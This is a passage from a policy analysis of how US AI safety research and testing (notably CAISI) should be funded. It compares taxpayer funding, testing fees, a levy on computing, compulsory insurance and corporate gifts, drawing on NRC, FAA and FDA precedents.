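| One year's budget | Fall in the chance of extinction needed to break even | As a share of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI now, $10m | 1 in 340 million | 0.00003% |
| Equipped CAISI, $84m | 1 in 40 million | 0.00025% |
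| $1bn | 1 in 3.4 million | 0.003% |
| 1% of GDP, $310bn | 1 in 11,000 | 0.9% |

The first three thresholds are very low. At the $0.75 million a life implied by asteroid spending, the equipped CAISI would need to lower the risk by only 1 in 3 million. At $10 million a life, even if the chance of extinction from AI were 0.001%, the equipped CAISI would have to remove only about 0.25% of that chance.

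Such small reductions in risk are easy to claim on paper. This is a weakness of the cost-benefit test, because nobody can tell a programme that lowers the risk by 1 in 40 million from one that does nothing. A badly designed safety test could even increase the danger by making an unsafe model look safe. Supporters of a budget therefore still have to explain how the work would prevent harm.

Shulman and Thornley come closest to connecting the two approaches. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They think it would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. Using a low value of $7 million per life and a high discount rate of 7%, they value this at $646 billion, so the package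 passes a cost-benefit test.

At most $10 billion of the package, or $1 billion a year, would go to AI safety and governance. Most of the rest is for biosecurity, where agencies have long lists of products and equipment to buy. Shulman and Thornley don't test the AI part separately, and the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if that part achieved nothing. Still, their figure shows that people can place a very high value on preventing catastrophe and propose spending only a small fraction of that value on AI safety.

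The research field could probably absorb only $70–135 million more in 2027 than in 2026, so a government that accepted Jones's figures couldn't spend most of the money on research at first. But if preventing a catastrophe is worth trillions of dollars, it makes sense to expand the field even at a cost per researcher that would seem excessive in other fields. Jones doesn't settle who should pay, but mentions a tax on AI chips as one possibility.

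## Should taxpayers or AI companies pay?

AI companies should probably pay for testing their own models and for most of the work on tests and standards. Taxpayers should pay for basic research and for checks on models whose developers the government can't charge. Either group could afford it. A levy of about 0.1% on leading developers' spending on computing would probably raise the $84 million a year that IFP's "equipped" CAISI would cost. It is harder to say how the source of the money affects which research gets done and how independent the researchers are.

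### Why companies underfund some safety research

Suppose a research project costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm. Five leading developers would each save $4 million, and the public would get the other $30 million. No company would spend $10 million alone to save $4 million, but the five might share the cost, since together they would save $20 million. If each would save only $1 million, they would lose money even if they shared the cost, and the government would probably have to pay.

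In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) gives several reasons a developer might gain so little from safety research. Competitors can use the results without paying for them. If an accident does more damage than a company can pay for, the victims bear the rest of the cost. A company that delays a model to study a rare danger may lose customers to a faster rival. Trout thinks bankruptcy matters less than the race for customers, because the largest developers could survive a $20 billion claim, though some start-ups couldn't.

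Companies have a good commercial reason to fund other safety work. Customers don't want a chatbot that invents facts, so the company that fixes this will win business. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both safer and more useful. Since the hacks of 2026, business customers probably care more about whether an AI agent might attack someone else's computers. Companies have much less commercial reason to study whether a far more capable model would resist correction, or to look for entirely different ways to build AI.

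Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included biased AI, a similar share wanted it prioritized more, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout infers from this that companies mainly neglect catastrophic risks. That is plausible, but the survey measured what researchers want, not how much companies would underspend without public help.

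### How nuclear power and aviation split the bill

Fees and special taxes pay for most of the regulation of American nuclear power, aviation and medicines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, also regulates food, but taxpayers pay for almost all of its food regulation.

| Programme | Share from fees or special taxes | How the government collects it | What general taxation covers |
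|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, FY2026 | 84% | Hourly charges and annual fees | Preparing for new reactor types, homeland security, fee exemptions |
| FAA's regular budget, FY2025 | 93% | Taxes on tickets, cargo and fuel | Part of daily operations and some airport grants |
| FDA's human drugs programme, FY2026 | 73% | Fees on drug companies | The rest of the programme |
| FDA's human foods programme, FY2026 | 1% | Small fees, such as for repeat inspections | Nearly everything |

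The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges companies $337 an hour for work such as reviewing their applications and inspecting their plants. It then divides most of its remaining costs among licence holders as annual fees. In *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the NRC expects to collect about $188 million from the hourly charges and $631 million from the annual fees. The hourly rate also covers management and offices, so a reviewer who does 1,481 hours of direct work a year costs companies about $499,000.

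Taxpayers cover the rest, including $19 million to prepare for advanced reactors, which few companies operate yet. The law also has taxpayers fund university research, although the NRC lists no money for it in 2026.

Fees can become harder to manage when an agency shrinks. The NRC's hourly rate rose from $318, mainly because the agency expects to have about 121 fewer people doing direct work, so each hour of that work has to cover more of the overheads. The NRC is also capping its charges for some reviews. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) objected to the proposed caps because no appropriation would cover their cost, as one had for earlier fee relief. If a review costs more than its cap, other licence holders or taxpayers have to pay the difference, or the NRC has to do less work.

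There is little evidence that fees have made the NRC lenient. In the 1990s, licence holders covered nearly all of its costs, and they complained that its inspectors demanded too much. A plant owner can't punish a strict inspector by withholding the fee, because Congress sets the NRC's budget and the fees are compulsory.

Aviation relies on taxes that passengers pay, which go into a trust fund that Congress created in 1970. A domestic passenger pays 7.5% of the ticket price plus $5.30 for most flights, and there are separate taxes on international travel, cargo and fuel. The FAA's *Airport and Airway Trust Fund (AATF) Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the revenue at $23.1 billion a year. In FY2025, the fund paid for all of the FAA's $280 million research account and most of its regular budget. The fund's share of the FAA's total budget was about half if we include $17.5 billion of extra money for infrastructure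 and air traffic control.

The fund also needs money from general taxation when people fly less. In FY2022, after the pandemic had cut travel, general taxation covered 30% of the FAA's regular budget. The FAA explains that Congress must also renew the taxes periodically. When they lapsed for two weeks in 2011, the government lost roughly $400 million.

Airlines have little direct influence over the taxes that help fund the FAA, because Congress sets the rates. The FAA's failures with the Boeing 737 MAX had more to do with its reliance on Boeing's employees than with its funding. So a regulator can have an independent source of money and still depend on a company for information.

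### What drug fees show about independence

The drug industry's fees are more worrying because companies help negotiate what the FDA will do with them. Congress introduced the fees in 1992, partly because companies wanted faster reviews, and renews them every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate in private and send Congress a letter describing their agreement, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*. The FDA meets separately with patients and other members of the public. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor of government, told the watchdog group POGO for *FDA Depends on Industry Funding* that the FDA is unique in how far industry sets its agenda.

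The fees have also done a lot of good. They paid for more reviewers, and the FDA cleared its backlog. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000–310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons cost no more than about 56,000. On those figures the benefit was at least three times the harm, but the harm estimate leaves out patients who took ineffective drugs that stayed on the market.

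The deadlines that came with the fees may have made reviews less careful. A 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that withdrawals were 5.5 times more common among drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline, as Claims Journal (2008) reported. The FDA disputed the result, according to the Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* If the study is right, the problem is rushing to meet a deadline, which could also happen at an agency funded entirely by taxpayers.

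Critics also blame industry influence for particular approvals. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) gives the example of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved against the advice of its expert committee. Another is Elevidys, a treatment for muscular dystrophy, which an FDA official approved after it missed the main goals of a large trial. The agency restricted its use after two teenagers died of liver failure. It is hard to know how much the fees contributed, because patients with serious diseases also press for approval and would do so whoever paid the reviewers.

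Fees have not protected the FDA from politics either. The government laid off nearly 3,500 FDA employees in 2025, and the agency stops collecting fees during government shutdowns.

Fees can also gradually replace public money. The law requires drug fees to add to appropriations, but between FY2021 and FY2026 fees for the FDA's human drugs programme rose by 39%, while its public funding stayed at about $690 million despite inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) shows that the administration wants to cut this to $632 million in FY2027. The National Law Review's *FDA’s Budget Proposals Seek to Increase User Fees, Advance MAHA Agenda* (2026) describes a general shift by the agency's leaders from taxpayer funding to industry funding.

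Congress could reduce companies' bargaining power by making the fees permanent, a proposal that the National Academies discuss in a report on drug safety. It already doesn't have to renew the FDA's tobacco fees, which cover the whole tobacco programme. An AI fee could work the same way, with Congress setting the budget and the testing agency setting its own deadlines. Developers should also pay the same amount whether their model passes or fails.

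### A levy on chips or computing

The chip tax that Jones mentions, or a levy on computing, needn't have a high rate. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, as Gan reports from the company's accounts. At that pace it would spend about $22 billion a year. Suppose a levy covers several developers that spend $100 billion a year in total. The rate is then:

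Levy rate = safety budget ÷ spending that the levy covers

| Yearly safety budget | Levy rate | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| $84m (equipped CAISI) | 0.084% | $19m |
| $158m (with higher pay, more computing and more models) | 0.16% | $35m |
| $1bn | 1% | $222m |

If the levy applied to only half as much spending, each rate would double, but the equipped CAISI would still need a rate of only 0.17%.

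Fixing the rate permanently would be a mistake. Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, so a fixed rate would have collected four times as much from the company. Safety research couldn't grow that fast without wasting a lot of money, and a later fall in computing spending could cause the kind of funding crash that hurt young medical researchers. Congress could choose the safety budget and have the agency recalculate the rate every year to match, as the NRC does with its fees.

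A tax on chip sales would be easier to collect, because only a few companies sell most advanced chips. But hospitals, universities and AI safety researchers also buy these chips, so they would need exemptions or refunds. A levy on computing could apply only to the leading developers, but the government would have to check their accounts and include any computing they rent abroad. Revenue from either tax would fall if the government slowed AI development, perhaps just when it wanted more safety research.

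Companies would probably pass some of the cost on to their customers. That seems fair, since people who use AI would help pay to make it safer, as air passengers do for aviation. But a levy of 0.1% wouldn't discourage anyone from building a dangerous model. A tax meant to do that would have to be much higher, and Congress would have to base the rate on the harm, not the research budget.

### Fees for testing

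Testing fees would suit work that CAISI does for a particular developer. The 39 monitoring and testing specialists in IFP's equipped CAISI would cost about $22 million a year, including support staff and computing. If they tested 30 models a year, the fee would be about $740,000 per model. A leading developer could easily pay that, but a university or small company might not be able to, so the law should include exemptions.

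CAISI can't sensibly charge such a fee now, because developers choose whether to let it test their models, and a fee would give them a reason to refuse. Congress would first have to make testing compulsory for the most capable models. Even then, CAISI would need public money to investigate older models after an incident and to test Chinese models, whose developers it probably couldn't force to pay.

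### Compulsory insurance

Trout proposes requiring a few leading developers to insure against specified catastrophes for at least $2 billion each. The government would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together, and would not let them use insurers they own individually. Each member would pay for the mutual's safety research and benefit from it, which would solve the problem of competitors using the results for free.

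Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6–10% of the amount insured for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120–200 million a year. If five developers paid this and the mutual spent 5% of the premiums on research (both numbers are hypothetical), research would get $30–50 million a year. A mutual might charge less, because it has no outside shareholders and returns surplus money to its members.

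Nuclear power provides some support for the idea. After Three Mile Island, American power companies formed a mutual insurer that requires members to join the industry's own inspection body. But the plants already had liability insurance from another company when the accident happened. Trout suggests that a mutual may work better, though government regulation also got tougher after the accident, so it is hard to tell how much effect the insurance had.

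Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, acknowledges that insurers have little experience of AI catastrophes and would struggle to judge how risky each developer is, and that few would willingly offer more than $500 million of cover. If the law only punishes companies for falling below normal industry practice, a single insurer might also avoid research that would raise that standard. Trout therefore favours making developers pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were.

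A mutual insurer might pay for tests of dangerous capabilities or better ways to control AI agents, because these could reduce its members' claims. It would have little reason to fund a new kind of AI that its members don't sell, so Trout still considers public grants essential. Insurance also gives companies no extra reason to prevent damage, such as human extinction, that exceeds the most they could ever have to pay.

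### Gifts of cash and computing

Gifts are the quickest way to get company money into public research because they don't need a new law, but they are also the easiest to withdraw. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the money in the UK's Alignment Project, so losing it would noticeably reduce the number of grants. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) quotes Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, warning against relying too much on foreign technology companies. Civo competes with some of them, but his concern is reasonable.

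The risk depends on what the gift pays for. A mathematician with a grant for alignment theory has little reason to please OpenAI. A government scientist deciding whether OpenAI's next model is dangerous shouldn't depend on OpenAI for a salary. Free computing can also create dependence, because researchers may build their work around one company's models and then lose access after publishing an unwelcome result.

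Public agencies can accept gifts for outside research if companies commit the money for several years and have no say in which projects get it or what researchers publish. The agencies should pay their own testers from appropriations or compulsory fees.

### Safety research and scarce computing

More money won't immediately create more chips, so a developer that increases its safety research may have to take computing from customers or from research that makes AI more capable. Gan compares these two sources in a model of a single company. The model contains no prices or public grants, so it can't show whether taxpayers or companies should pay. However, it assumes the total supply of computing is fixed. Under that assumption, a public grant could compensate a company for moving computing to safety, but it couldn't increase the total.

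In the model, taking computing from customers reduces the service they get now but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each more dangerous model arrives. In the baseline, this reduces the risk by 25% more for the same amount of computing. But customers wait longer for better models, and for the extra computing they will get once the company reaches the most advanced model in the scenario and no longer needs that computing for capability research.

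The better source depends on how much of that computing customers can eventually use. If they can use all of it, delay causes a large loss of service. Taking computing from customers then reduces risk by 0.084 per unit of lost service, compared with 0.062 for taking it from capability research. If they can use none of it, the figure for customers is still 0.084, but the figure for capability research rises to 0.111. The two sources are equally good if customers end up with 63.5% of all computing.

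Capability research becomes the better source if it starts with more than 64% of the computing, or if customers would gain little from having more. A large enough safety programme should draw on both, because each further unit of computing taken from customers causes a larger loss. If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, the case for taking computing from customers gets stronger.

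At least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts. Gan concludes that the resources for extra safety work there should come from capability research. But the 73% also includes free users and Anthropic's internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. Gan's model also leaves out how rivals would respond. If one company slowed its capability research and a less careful competitor took the lead, the public might not be any safer.

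A levy or grant wouldn't determine which uses of computing a company cuts. If Congress wanted the cuts to come from capability research, it would have to write that into the law and check how companies classify their work. Checking would be difficult because some safety research also makes models more capable. Grants to outside researchers who need less computing would largely avoid the problem.

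### Which costs suit which source

The government could split the cost of IFP's equipped CAISI between AI companies and taxpayers. Fees could cover up to $22 million for monitoring and testing, but not the work on foreign models. A levy on leading developers could pay $40 million for developing tests and standards, which benefit the whole industry. General taxation would cover the remaining $22 million or so, because that money pays for bringing experts into government, sharing findings and working with other countries.

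General taxation should also fund most basic alignment research, because the results may take years to become useful and could show that the industry's whole approach is unsafe. Congress already funds some regulatory science this way. The FDA's toxicology research centre receives $72 million a year, all from taxpayers. A levy on AI companies could add to public grants for AI safety, provided that the companies had no role in choosing the projects.

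Taxpayers would have to pay most of the early costs in any case. CAISI needs staff and working tests before Congress can reasonably require developers to submit their models and pay for testing. If CAISI needs a secure site, fees could later repay part of the $155–275 million for it, but waiting for the fees would delay the site.
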